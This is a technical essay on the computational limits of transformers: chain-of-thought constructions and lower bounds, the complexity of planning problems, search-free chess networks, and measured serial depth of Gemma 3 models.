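The difficulty for a transformer is that attention computes averages instead of sums. If the head is at cell h after i steps, averaging the moves gives h/i. Cell 4 therefore looks like 0.4 at step 10 and like 0.2 at step 20, and the model can't match the two directly. But it can also compute 1/i by averaging, and Merrill and Sabharwal combine the two numbers with a function they call the layer-norm hash:

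φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y), rescaled to length 1.

Transformers already contain a normalisation step that does this kind of rescaling. It removes the common factor 1/i, so (0.4, 0.1) at step 10 and (0.2, 0.05) at step 20, which both point in the direction (4, 1), give the same vector. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 if they differ. Attention can therefore find earlier steps when the head was at the current cell. A small extra term in the score favours later steps, so attention selects the most recent visit. If there was no earlier visit, the cell is blank. A similar lookup reads the original input. The feed-forward network then applies the table of rules, and the model emits the next entry.

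The transformer thus needs one token per step of the machine and a fixed number of layers, however long the computation runs. But the arithmetic must be very precise. For cells 4 and 5, the product is about 0.999. For cells 1,000 and 1,001, it is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, so it rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it is unlikely to describe how a trained model works.

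Turing machines also overstate how many steps an algorithm needs, because the head moves only one cell at a time. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on a computer that can read any memory address directly, but simulating those steps on a Turing machine can take about n² log n. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, avoid this slowdown by having the model record pairs of addresses and values, so that attention can find the latest value at any address. Each instruction then takes about log² n tokens, or log n if the program doesn't multiply or divide. Textbook algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes, keep almost their usual running times. But the proof requires either a transformer whose width grows slowly with the input or one modified to use a recurrent layer or vectors in place of written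 tokens.

### One token per gate

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates by generating roughly T tokens. Each token is the value of one gate, and the gates are ordered so that each comes after its inputs. The position encoding, the vector that marks a token's place in the sequence, stores the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's value from them. For example, to evaluate x₂ AND (NOT x₁) with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

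The number of tokens in the chain depends on the circuit's size, not its depth. A million gates in one long line take as many tokens as a million gates in ten wide levels. But a single pass may handle the second circuit without any intermediate tokens, so chains are most useful when the circuit is deep.

This construction works with constant precision, where the gain doesn't depend on any conjecture. A single constant-precision pass can't compute parity on long inputs, but a chain of linear length is enough. The theorem's weakness is that the position encodings contain the circuit, so each input length may need its own model. Like the non-uniform circuits described earlier, such a family of models could even "solve" the halting problem. Merrill and Sabharwal's exact match with P is therefore a better guide to what one fixed model could do.

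The same paper tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch, with vectors of 512 numbers, eight attention heads and varying depth. Each model trained for a million steps on freshly generated problems, under one of three conditions. Some models learned to give only the answer. Others learned to write the intermediate results and read them back. In the third condition, called "hint", models learned to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions but couldn't read them back. This condition tests whether chains help merely because they give the model more to learn from.

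| Task | Content of the chain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combine a list of rearrangements of five objects | The combined rearrangement so far | About 20% correct without a chain in most cases, the same as guessing; models did well only with a chain |
| Square a number again and again, keeping the remainder after division by a prime | The result after each squaring | Hard to learn without a chain; one layer was enough with it |
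| Find the output of a random circuit | The type, input values and output value of each gate | The chain did better than the hint at every comparison, especially in shallow models |

In the squaring task, for example, a model that starts from 3 and works modulo the prime 101 writes 9, 81, 97, 16, 54. Cryptographers assume that no amount of parallel hardware can speed up repeated squaring much when the modulus is a product of two large primes. But the experiment used single primes below 1,000, for which Fermat's little theorem gives a shortcut.

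For comparison, the researchers also had models add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7, which can be done in parallel. Shallow models with hints did this at moderate lengths, although a chain still helped on longer inputs. The results across the tasks fit the serial limit, and the hint condition makes it unlikely that extra training signal explains the whole benefit of a chain. But the theorem doesn't predict failure at any particular length, and the models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied did learn the pairwise shortcut for rearrangements. Some models that failed without a chain may therefore not have learned a solution that their layers could compute.

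### Arithmetic, equations and dynamic programming

Feng and colleagues asked whether the kind of working that people write in mathematics is enough. Their first task was to evaluate an expression with brackets, where all numbers are remainders after division by a prime p. With p = 11, a chain might read

(2 + 5) × 3 − 4 = 7 × 3 − 4 = 10 − 4 = 6.

In the first task, evaluating expressions, each step of the chain carries out one operation and copies the rest. The second task was to solve m linear equations in m unknowns by eliminating one unknown at a time. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either task at every length without intermediate steps, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. With a chain of intermediate steps, five layers are enough for the expressions and four for the equations, at a fixed width.

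The result also extends to dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into many subproblems and solves each from the answers to earlier ones. A typical case is edit distance, the fewest single-letter edits that turn one word into another. The method computes this count for every pair of beginnings of the two words. Each count depends on three neighbouring counts, for deleting, inserting or replacing a letter. A transformer of constant size can write out such answers in order, provided that each depends on only a few others and that a small network can compute it. The proof simplifies token generation by having the model output numbers directly and read them back.

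Feng and colleagues also trained models on four tasks, with a million examples of each: evaluating arithmetic expressions, solving equations, computing edit distance, and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Three-layer models that wrote out a chain of thought scored nearly perfectly on all four. The hardest equations had five unknowns and required about 500 tokens without a mistake. Models with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, and their scores fell as the problems grew. On the arithmetic task, accuracy with a chain of thought stayed above 95% even when 30% of the training examples lacked a step and had a corrupted token.

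### How long a chain has to be

These constructions show how many tokens are enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for several problems, a much shorter chain can't work. The proofs assume hard attention, where each head attends only to its single best match, and don't rely on unproven conjectures. The table leaves out constant factors.

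| Problem | Shortest possible chain | Best known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | N |
| Product of two N-digit binary numbers | N, even for the middle digit alone | N log N for all digits |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Route through a network with E one-way links between V points | E log V | E log V |

The proof for parity first fixes some of the input bits so that the model's attention heads attend to them. After that, each internal vector depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits. Each token of the chain then depends on only a few bits, and fixing those bits for every token fixes the whole chain, including the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free, and changing them doesn't affect the answer. But flipping any bit changes the parity, so the chain can't be that short.

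The same method shows that, in this model, every regular language needs either no chain or a chain of linear length. The cup task needs a chain of linear length, because a model that tracks the cups can compute parity.

It is less certain how far this applies to real models, because they spread their attention over many positions. Parity, multiplication and the median are in TC0, so no one has ruled out that transformers with ordinary attention could compute them with short chains or none. In practice, trained models still seem to need long chains. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that contained only every kth partial result. The models succeeded when k was at most about three. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

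The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. Amiri and colleagues prove that the length of a chain of thought for parity must grow faster than any polynomial if the chain consists only of dots. In their experiments, dots helped much less than partial results, even when there were far more dots than input bits.

### One long chain against many short ones

A developer could instead use the same number of tokens on many short, independent chains and take a majority vote. This adds parallel work but hardly any serial steps, so circuit theory suggests it should be a poor substitute for one long chain on serial problems. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) examines this with the task of finding which of two points in a network is connected to a starting point, when exactly one of them is. If L is not contained in TC0, one chain of polynomial length solves the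 problem, while a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than chance. The vote is a threshold operation, so the short chains and the vote together still fit in a TC0 circuit.

That comparison is extreme, because realistic short chains are longer than a constant. For a finer one, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that each step of a chain can reveal only the neighbours of one point. They consider networks with d junctions in a row, where two paths lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l. A chain of slightly more than 2ld steps almost always reaches the destination when d is large. With a budget of (1 − δ) × 1.5ld steps, the chance of a correct answer is at most

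½ + exp(−¾δ²d).

The budget is longer than the shortest route, which has length ld, but the model can't tell at a junction which path is short. To finish in time, it must guess the short path at unusually many junctions, and the chance of this falls exponentially with d. A majority vote therefore needs exponentially many short chains to match one long chain.

This exponential gap depends on the assumption about what one step can reveal, which Mirtaheri and colleagues justify by analogy with known limits on transformers but do not prove. Their experiments support such a gap. In both small transformers trained on the task and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, there was a range in which making up for a slightly shorter chain took many extra samples. When they trained small models by reinforcement learning, the chains gradually grew longer, even though the models had no examples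 of long chains to copy.

### What training can find

Merrill and Sabharwal note that the upper bounds in these results also limit trained models, but the constructions show only that suitable weights exist, and training might never produce them.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) show in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that this gap could be large. They study which problems a model can learn from short examples and then solve at much greater lengths. They idealise training by assuming that the model settles on a simple rule that fits the examples and relies on counting and on nearby tokens. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of marking position, such a model can be guaranteed to extend its chains to longer inputs only on problems in TC0. A chain raises a transformer's expressive power far beyond TC0, but this gain disappears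 when the model must be guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs.

The Turing machine simulation requires the model to find the last time the head was at a given cell, and trained transformers tend to fail at this lookup when the text is longer than in training. They also have trouble copying long arbitrary strings. Kraus and colleagues get around both problems by changing what the model writes. Each cell gets its own label, called a signpost token, and the log records changes of value instead of values. If the entries for a cell are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", the cell changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now contains 1. The model can find this by counting, without having to identify the last entry. With these changes, chains can again simulate any Turing machine and extend to longer inputs, and their length stays proportional to the machine's running time.

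The number of labels must grow with the input, so a fixed vocabulary eventually runs out. But a real model has a limited context window, and N/2 labels are enough for a window of N tokens. In experiments with six-layer models trained on lengths up to 30, logging changes let the models compute parity at up to twice that length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. On rearrangements of five objects, labels alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the log of changes improved performance further.

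Feng and colleagues had found that models using ordinary chains could also handle problems slightly longer than those they trained on. Their three-layer model, trained on expressions with up to 15 operators, still did well on expressions with 16 to 18. This small extension doesn't contradict the barrier, which concerns guarantees as lengths grow.

The same formats helped language models that had not been specially trained on them. Kraus and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompts of three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and used ordinary numbers as labels. Scores on logical formulas and rearrangements generally rose, with larger gains on longer problems. It remains unclear how to write such a log for everyday problems, because it is much harder to decide what the cells should be and which changes to record.

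## Whether planning needs long serial computation

The third premise of the argument from architecture is that planning often needs more serial steps than one forward pass allows. For some planning problems, this follows from standard conjectures in complexity theory. Other planning problems are easy enough for a fairly shallow network to solve, or so hard that written reasoning would not help either. Training can also do the serial work in advance and store the results in a model's weights, as it does in chess.

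### Three versions of the problem

The difficulty of planning depends on how the input describes the world.

In the simplest version of planning, the input lists every state of the world and every action that leads from one state to another. The planner must find a path from the current state to a goal. This is the same as finding a route when some roads are one-way, and it is NL-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NL. If TC0 and NL differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass for inputs of every size. But about log n layers are enough, because a network can join pairs of short paths into longer ones, much as it combines swaps of cups.

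The next version adds chance by making the problem a Markov decision process, in which an action leads to one of several states with known probabilities and earns a reward. The planner must find a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, with the highest expected total reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this is P-complete, whether the process stops after a fixed number of steps or continues forever. Most likely, then, it has no fast parallel algorithm, and depth that grows like a fixed power of log n is not enough. They also proved that fast parallel algorithms exist if the outcome of every action is certain. Ordinary algorithms solve all these cases in polynomial time, so a chain of thought of polynomial length is enough.

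In the last version, the input doesn't list the states. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analysed a standard format called STRIPS, where a state consists of conditions that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and postconditions, which hold after it. To unstack block A from block B, for example, A must be on B, nothing may be on A, and the hand must be free. Afterwards the hand holds A and nothing is on B. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states, so a short description can define an enormous graph.

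Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Planning belongs to this class because a program can try every possible halfway state and then check each half of the plan in the same way, which takes little memory but a very long time. Planning is among the hardest problems in the class because a planner's actions can simulate the steps of a Turing machine.

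Plans in this format can also be extremely long. Suppose there are 20 switches in a row, all off. The planner can turn on a switch only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those switches off. The switches work like a binary counter, so turning them all on takes 1,048,575 actions.

| What the input contains | Complexity | One pass with a fixed number of layers | Deeper network | Chain of thought of polynomial length |
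|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states and actions, with certain outcomes | NL-complete | Fails at some sizes, unless TC0 = NL | About log n layers are enough | Enough |
| All states and actions, with uncertain outcomes | P-complete | Fails at some sizes, unless TC0 = P | No fixed power of log n is enough, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm | Enough |
| Conditions and rules for changing them | PSPACE-complete | Provably fails at some sizes | Even polynomially many layers are not enough, unless P = PSPACE | Not enough, unless P = PSPACE |

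STRIPS planning is the hardest of the three, but in its general form it doesn't support the third premise. Liu and colleagues note that for problems believed to lie beyond P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of computation, not the number of serial steps. If writing doesn't make a problem solvable, its difficulty can't explain why models write. Only problems that are too serial for one pass but feasible with a chain can support the premise, and Markov decision processes are the clearest example.

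Particular planning tasks can be much easier than the general problem. Bylander found that STRIPS planning stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two postconditions. But if each action changes a single condition and requires only that certain conditions be true, planning takes polynomial time. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks is in this group, since one can always put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is still NP-hard. Complexity also varies widely when chance is involved. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) found in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* that it ranges from highly parallel classes to exponential space, depending on how the input describes the process and which policies are allowed.

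### Working backwards from the last step

A small example shows where the serial steps come from. A machine has four weeks of use left. In good condition it earns 56 a week, and after each week of running it is equally likely to stay good or become worn. A worn machine earns 32 a week and stays worn unless the owner spends a week repairing it. It earns nothing during that week but starts the next in good condition.

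The value of a state is the most that the owner can expect to earn from it in the time left. If V_k(s) is the value of state s with k weeks left, then

V_k(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is what action a earns this week, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. With no weeks left, every value is zero, so the calculation starts from the end.

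| Weeks left | Value if good | Worn, and the owner runs it | Worn, and the owner repairs it | Better choice if worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 32 | 0 | Run |
| 2 | 56 + (56 + 32)/2 = 100 | 32 + 32 = 64 | 56 | Run |
| 3 | 56 + (100 + 64)/2 = 138 | 32 + 64 = 96 | 100 | Repair |
| 4 | 56 + (138 + 100)/2 = 175 | 32 + 100 = 132 | 138 | Repair |

A repair always costs 32 in lost earnings. With three weeks left, it is worthwhile, because a good machine for the last two weeks is worth 100 − 64 = 36 more than a worn one. With two weeks left, the gain is only 56 − 32 = 24, which is less than the repair costs. The right choice therefore depends on the time left, and the owner can't work it out for one row without the values in the row above.

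This doesn't prove that the work is serial, because tracking the cups also seems to take one step per swap. If the owner had no choices to make, each week's values would be weighted averages of later ones, and two weeks of averaging could be combined into one. If nothing happened by chance, a planner could record the best total between each pair of states over a stretch of time, then join the stretches in pairs. With both chance and choice, the best policy for the first stretch depends on the values at its end. A summary that works for any such values may have to cover exponentially many policies, and nobody knows a compact alternative.

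A planning problem can encode a circuit. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A state in which the agent chooses between two successors acts as an OR gate, because it is worth 1 if either successor is. A state in which a coin toss picks the successor acts as an AND gate, because it is worth 1 only if both successors are. Deciding whether the agent can be certain of winning then means computing the circuit's output, which is the standard P-complete problem.

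Approximate answers can be much easier to compute. Many decision models discount the future, so that a reward k steps away counts for only γᵏ of its size. If γ is 0.9, everything beyond the next 44 steps makes up less than 1% of the largest possible total. Forty-four rounds of the backward calculation are therefore accurate to within 1% of that total, however many states there are, and each round can process all the states in parallel. Even without discounting, if the rules stay the same from step to step, *Solving H Horizon Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to Log H* gives a method for finding a nearly optimal policy in time that grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

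### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that some decision problems remain serial even when an approximate answer would do. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They count sequential decision-making among these problems and support this with a theorem about a specially constructed environment.

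The agent in this environment sees a circuit of AND and OR gates with its input, and a separate chain of k gates that all output 1. Its first move commits it to either the circuit or the chain, and it then selects gates one at a time. If every gate it selected outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one. Otherwise it gets nothing. The maximum reward is therefore k if it chose the chain, or the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 if it chose the circuit.

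A nearly optimal first move shows roughly whether that depth is more than k. For a circuit of 1,000 gates, one could run the agent in parallel against chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. The length at which it starts to prefer the chain would give the circuit's depth to within a constant factor. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that even this estimate is P-complete. Unless every problem in P has a fast parallel algorithm, no fast parallel policy can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible reward. Discounting doesn't help because the whole reward comes at the end, at full size.

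Besides that conjecture, the argument depends on how the policy was produced. The theorem covers only policies that a program with very little memory could write down for each problem size. Liu and colleagues point out that a long serial training process might find a policy outside this group and compress it into a fast one. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound rules this out for a single transformer used at every problem size, because the bound holds for any fixed weights. The possibility remains if developers train a larger model for each larger problem, or if they care only about problems up to some size.

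The argument is weakest where it moves from the constructed environment to ordinary decisions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method might handle most practical cases, and that some applications can tolerate rare but very bad results. They cite two experiments to show that serial computation helps in practice. In the board game Hex, programs played better the more positions they searched before moving. In a simulated walking task with a humanoid body, networks with eight layers of width 256 did better than networks with four layers of width 4,096. The Hex result doesn't separate serial steps from total computation, since a larger search has more of both. The walking result is better evidence because the shallower networks were much bigger, although extra layers can also change how well a network trains.

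Liu and colleagues also argue that finding a good policy is serial, because an agent usually can't know the reward at step 100 without going through the first 99 steps. This limits learning, which can take as many steps as it needs during training. It doesn't show that a trained model needs a long computation each time it acts.

### Chess without search

Chess is the best-known case in which the search was done in advance, to produce training data. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million online games. Stockfish searches through many possible continuations, and the 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on a single processor. The largest transformer, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters,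 learned to predict these estimates. It rates every legal move and plays the one with the highest rating. The ratings are independent, so they can all be computed at once, and the longest chain of steps is hardly longer than a single pass.

This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is in the grandmaster range. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero, an earlier engine, which solved 95.6% using search. Memorisation can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also compared smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters but different depths. The share of puzzles solved rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, then fell to 79.5% with 32.

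The network did worse against other programs, with a Lichess rating of 2299. A gap of 600 points is very large in chess, but part of it may arise because ratings from the two groups of players are hard to compare. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them at classical time controls, where players have hours to think.

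The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. In such positions, it predicted a close to 100% chance of winning for many moves, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in these positions.

Leela Chess Zero, an older open-source engine, stores search results differently. It plays against itself using a tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on promising ones. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), its network learns to predict how often the search visited each move, so its weights contain a compressed record of a huge number of searches. Miłosz and colleagues trained a recent version further by having it play itself without search. The share of four-move checkmates it found rose from 77% to 81%. In most of the puzzles it newly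 solved, the original network had already ranked the winning move second or third. It did not improve on puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

These networks can look ahead as well as recall stored judgements. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that in some positions Leela's network represents future moves within one forward pass and uses them to choose its current move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and processes several lines of play. One pass is therefore enough for some planning, and stored knowledge reduces how much planning the network needs to do.

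Search still makes a network play much better than it does on its own. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, one Leela network was rated 2292 when it played the move to which it gave the highest probability of being best, and 2858 when it guided a tree search with 400 simulations. Better networks haven't replaced search at the top level. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that made Leela more than 100 points stronger and helped it win major computer tournaments against Stockfish, but Leela used it together with search.

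### A lookup table that plays perfectly

Chess endgame tables are an extreme form of stored planning. Programmers built them by working backwards from checkmate, much like the calculation for the machine above, and recorded the result of every position with up to seven pieces. A program that uses such a table plays these endings perfectly just by looking up the results.

In principle, a table could list the best action for every situation in any finite decision problem. A system that looked up its actions in this table would behave exactly like a perfect planner, but it would not plan in the sense used here, because whoever filled in the table had already worked out what each action would lead to. Good decisions therefore don't prove that a system carries out a long serial computation when it acts.

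The table's drawback is its size, because it needs a row for every state, and a world with 100 true-or-false conditions has about 10³⁰ states. If the goal can change, each goal needs its own table. Liu and colleagues calculate that a similar table for combining n rearrangements of five objects has 120ⁿ rows. For 40 rearrangements this is about 10⁸³ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, while a model that writes out the intermediate results needs only 40 short lines. They add that such large networks would need exponentially large amounts of training data.

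A trained network is far smaller than a lookup table because it exploits regularities. The chess transformer has fewer parameters than it had training examples, and it plays well in positions that were not in its training data. So whether planning can be stored in weights depends on whether the right actions follow a pattern that a network of manageable size can represent.

### When a stored policy is not enough

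Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare three things a network could store about a decision problem. A model of the environment gives the next state and the reward for each action. A policy gives the best action, and a value function gives the expected total reward. They prove that one of these can be easy to represent when another is very hard.

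In one example, an agent sees a logical formula with n variables. It can give up for a reward of 0.5, or it can set the variables one by one and receive 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 if not. Constant-depth circuits can compute the effect of every action. But the best first action depends on whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true, so finding either the policy or the value is NP-complete. Under the usual conjectures, a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can represent the rules of this game but not a policy that always plays it well. If P and NP differ, a chain of thought of polynomial length isn't enough either.

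In another example, the agent sees a circuit in which the value of every gate is unknown. Each action computes one gate, if its inputs are known, and the agent receives a reward if the final output is 1. The best policy is trivial, since the agent only has to pick a gate whose inputs are known, but predicting the reward from the start is P-complete because it requires evaluating the whole circuit. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) had already found a gap in representation complexity between models and value functions, but Feng and Zhong point out that the hard value function in that paper is still within TC0.

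The circuit example weakens the third premise, because the agent acts perfectly without foresight. The environment carries out one serial step after each action, and the agent reads the result. The agent needs long serial computation when it has to know the outcome before committing, as when it chooses whether to give up or go on.

Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) studied how much depth a stored policy needs in standard planning tasks in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* Their analysis covers networks that accept any number of objects, including transformers. They show how to turn a backward search into layers. To clear block B, for example, the network must find the block on top of it, then the block on top of that one, and so on until it reaches a block it can move. In this construction, the number of layers depends on the height of the stack.

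The test used networks trained on problems with about 10 objects and then applied to larger ones. The network must pick three matching objects in order in the assembly task, find a route between cities in the delivery task, and clear a given block in the block task.

| Task | Number of layers | Result with 10 objects | Result with 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 1 | 20% solved | None solved |
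| Assembly | 2 | All solved | All solved |
| Delivery | 3 | All solved | 23% solved |
| Delivery | Grows with the number of cities, up to 11 | All solved | All solved |
| Blocks | 3 | All solved, in 2.9 moves on average | All solved, in 15.7 moves on average |
| Blocks | Grows with the number of blocks, up to 8 | All solved, in 2.5 moves on average | All solved, in 3.5 moves on average |

The delivery results fit the third premise well, because a policy with three layers worked at the training size and mostly failed on larger maps. With the blocks, too little depth led to poor plans but not to failure, because moving free blocks to the table at random eventually clears the right one, so a shallow policy can be good enough when mistakes do little harm.

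These results are limited evidence about transformers because Mao and colleagues experimented with a different type of relational network. Their constructions also give a sufficient number of layers, which may be more than necessary. On very large maps, joining routes in pairs would need far fewer layers. Mao and colleagues expect the worst difficulties in tasks such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in tight spaces, where the order of the subgoals matters and a wrong push can make the goal impossible to reach. They think a transformer of fixed size is unlikely to solve such tasks in general.

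Chess suits stored policies because its rules and goal never change. A language model's prompt often contains the situation, the possible actions and the goal, so a stored policy would have to cover every combination of them. In the theorems about Markov decision processes, the decision problem is also the input.

Search can improve a language model's play even in games it has already learned. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes models that knew the rules of chess and other games and could judge positions, but played considerably better when they wrote out a search tree as tokens before choosing a move, or when a separate program ran the search for them. Planning in ordinary sentences had been less successful. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no language model was known by April 2026 to have reached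 competition-level chess by planning in sentences, although networks that don't search had played at a high level for two years.

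## How many serial steps real models take between tokens

The theorems about planning and serial computation concern inputs that can grow without limit, but a deployed model only handles inputs that fit in its context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Whether the third premise holds for real models therefore depends on how many serial steps one forward pass allows and how many a given plan needs.

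The simplest planning problem in the previous section was finding a route through one-way roads. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to solve it for any map of up to 128 places, and 80 layers for any map of up to 2.1 billion. But their construction also needs n³ blank padding tokens for a map of n places, because it checks every possible stopover between every pair of places in parallel. A window of a million tokens therefore has room for only about 100 places, which 32 layers can handle. With this method, the context window would limit an 80-layer model long before its depth did.

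Trained models come fairly close to such constructions. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers to combine lists of rearrangements of five objects. Each time the list doubled in length, the models needed 4.8 more layers, compared with four in the construction. Extra width helped much less. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it handle about seven more rearrangements.

### Measuring depth with circuits

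The number of layers is only a rough measure of serial computation, because layers differ in how many dependent steps they contain. It is also unclear whether a small operation such as normalisation should count as a layer of its own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure depth with circuits whose gates work on numbers instead of bits. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one, or it may apply a simple function to a single number. If a network with S weights computes the function f, its depth is

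Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P),

where C ranges over all circuits that compute f and have a size polynomial in S, and P ranges over the paths through C.

The maximum is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in a circuit. The definition takes the minimum because many circuits compute the same function, and some use more steps than necessary. The restriction on size excludes lookup tables, which store the answer to every possible input and would make even a very long calculation count as fairly shallow. This restriction makes little difference for current transformers. A lookup table has a depth of about n, the number of input values. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, n is about 38 million at its maximum length, and the model's ordinary circuit is already far shallower than that.

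Opaque serial depth is the greatest serial depth between one node that people can interpret and the next. The researcher marks these nodes, always including the prompt and the output. When a transformer writes text, every emitted token is also marked. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore has the same opaque serial depth as its last forward pass, although the whole computation is much deeper.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The output only multiplies and adds.

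| Part of the network | Steps to multiply | Steps to add | Steps to remove negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Adding four products takes two steps because the circuit adds them in pairs. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 47 operations. Widening each hidden layer to eight neurons raises the number of operations to 159 but the depth only to 11. A third hidden layer of four neurons would add four steps.

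### The numbers for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for the Gemma 3 family, whose weights anyone can download. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
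| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

A longer context adds few serial steps. An attention layer that covers the whole context sums over all T tokens twice, first to scale the attention weights and then to average the values, and each sum takes log₂ T steps. In the 1B model, only four of the 26 layers cover the whole context, and the others cover the last 512 tokens. Doubling the context therefore adds one step to each of eight sums, out of a total of more than 4,000 steps.

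These are steps of arithmetic, and a step of reasoning takes many of them. A layer of the 1B model with a 512-token window has a depth of 169 steps, 124 of which are levels of addition inside long sums. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier construction gives a better idea of how much reasoning fits into a pass. It uses two layers for each level of a circuit, so with the right weights, the 62 layers of the 27B model could evaluate 31 levels, or 31 successive choices and coin tosses in a planning problem that encodes a circuit. Nobody has proved that 62 layers can't evaluate many more levels.

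### What an upper bound shows

The figures for Gemma are upper bounds because finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is impractical. Researchers instead take some circuit that computes the same function and measure its depth. The bound for Gemma 3 27B shows that 11,662 rounds of simple operations are enough to reproduce everything the model computes between two tokens, though a different circuit might need far fewer. The bound doesn't show that the model makes good use of its depth. It also doesn't show that any particular problem is too hard for the model, since a problem that seems to take 20,000 steps may have a shortcut.

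Upper bounds are also a poor basis for ranking models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates a bound from a model's code, and its bounds for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. One reason is that the program may count adding a constant to a long sum as an extra step, although the circuit could include the constant as another term in the sum. They then ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of each layer's many feed-forward networks. This model used about as many weights per token as Gemma 3 12B, but the program calculated a depth bound of 4,096 for it and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

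Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less serial depth than ordinary ones. But their example had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in serial depth between the two. They also ran the example at only 512 tokens, whereas the Gemma figure is for 128,000.

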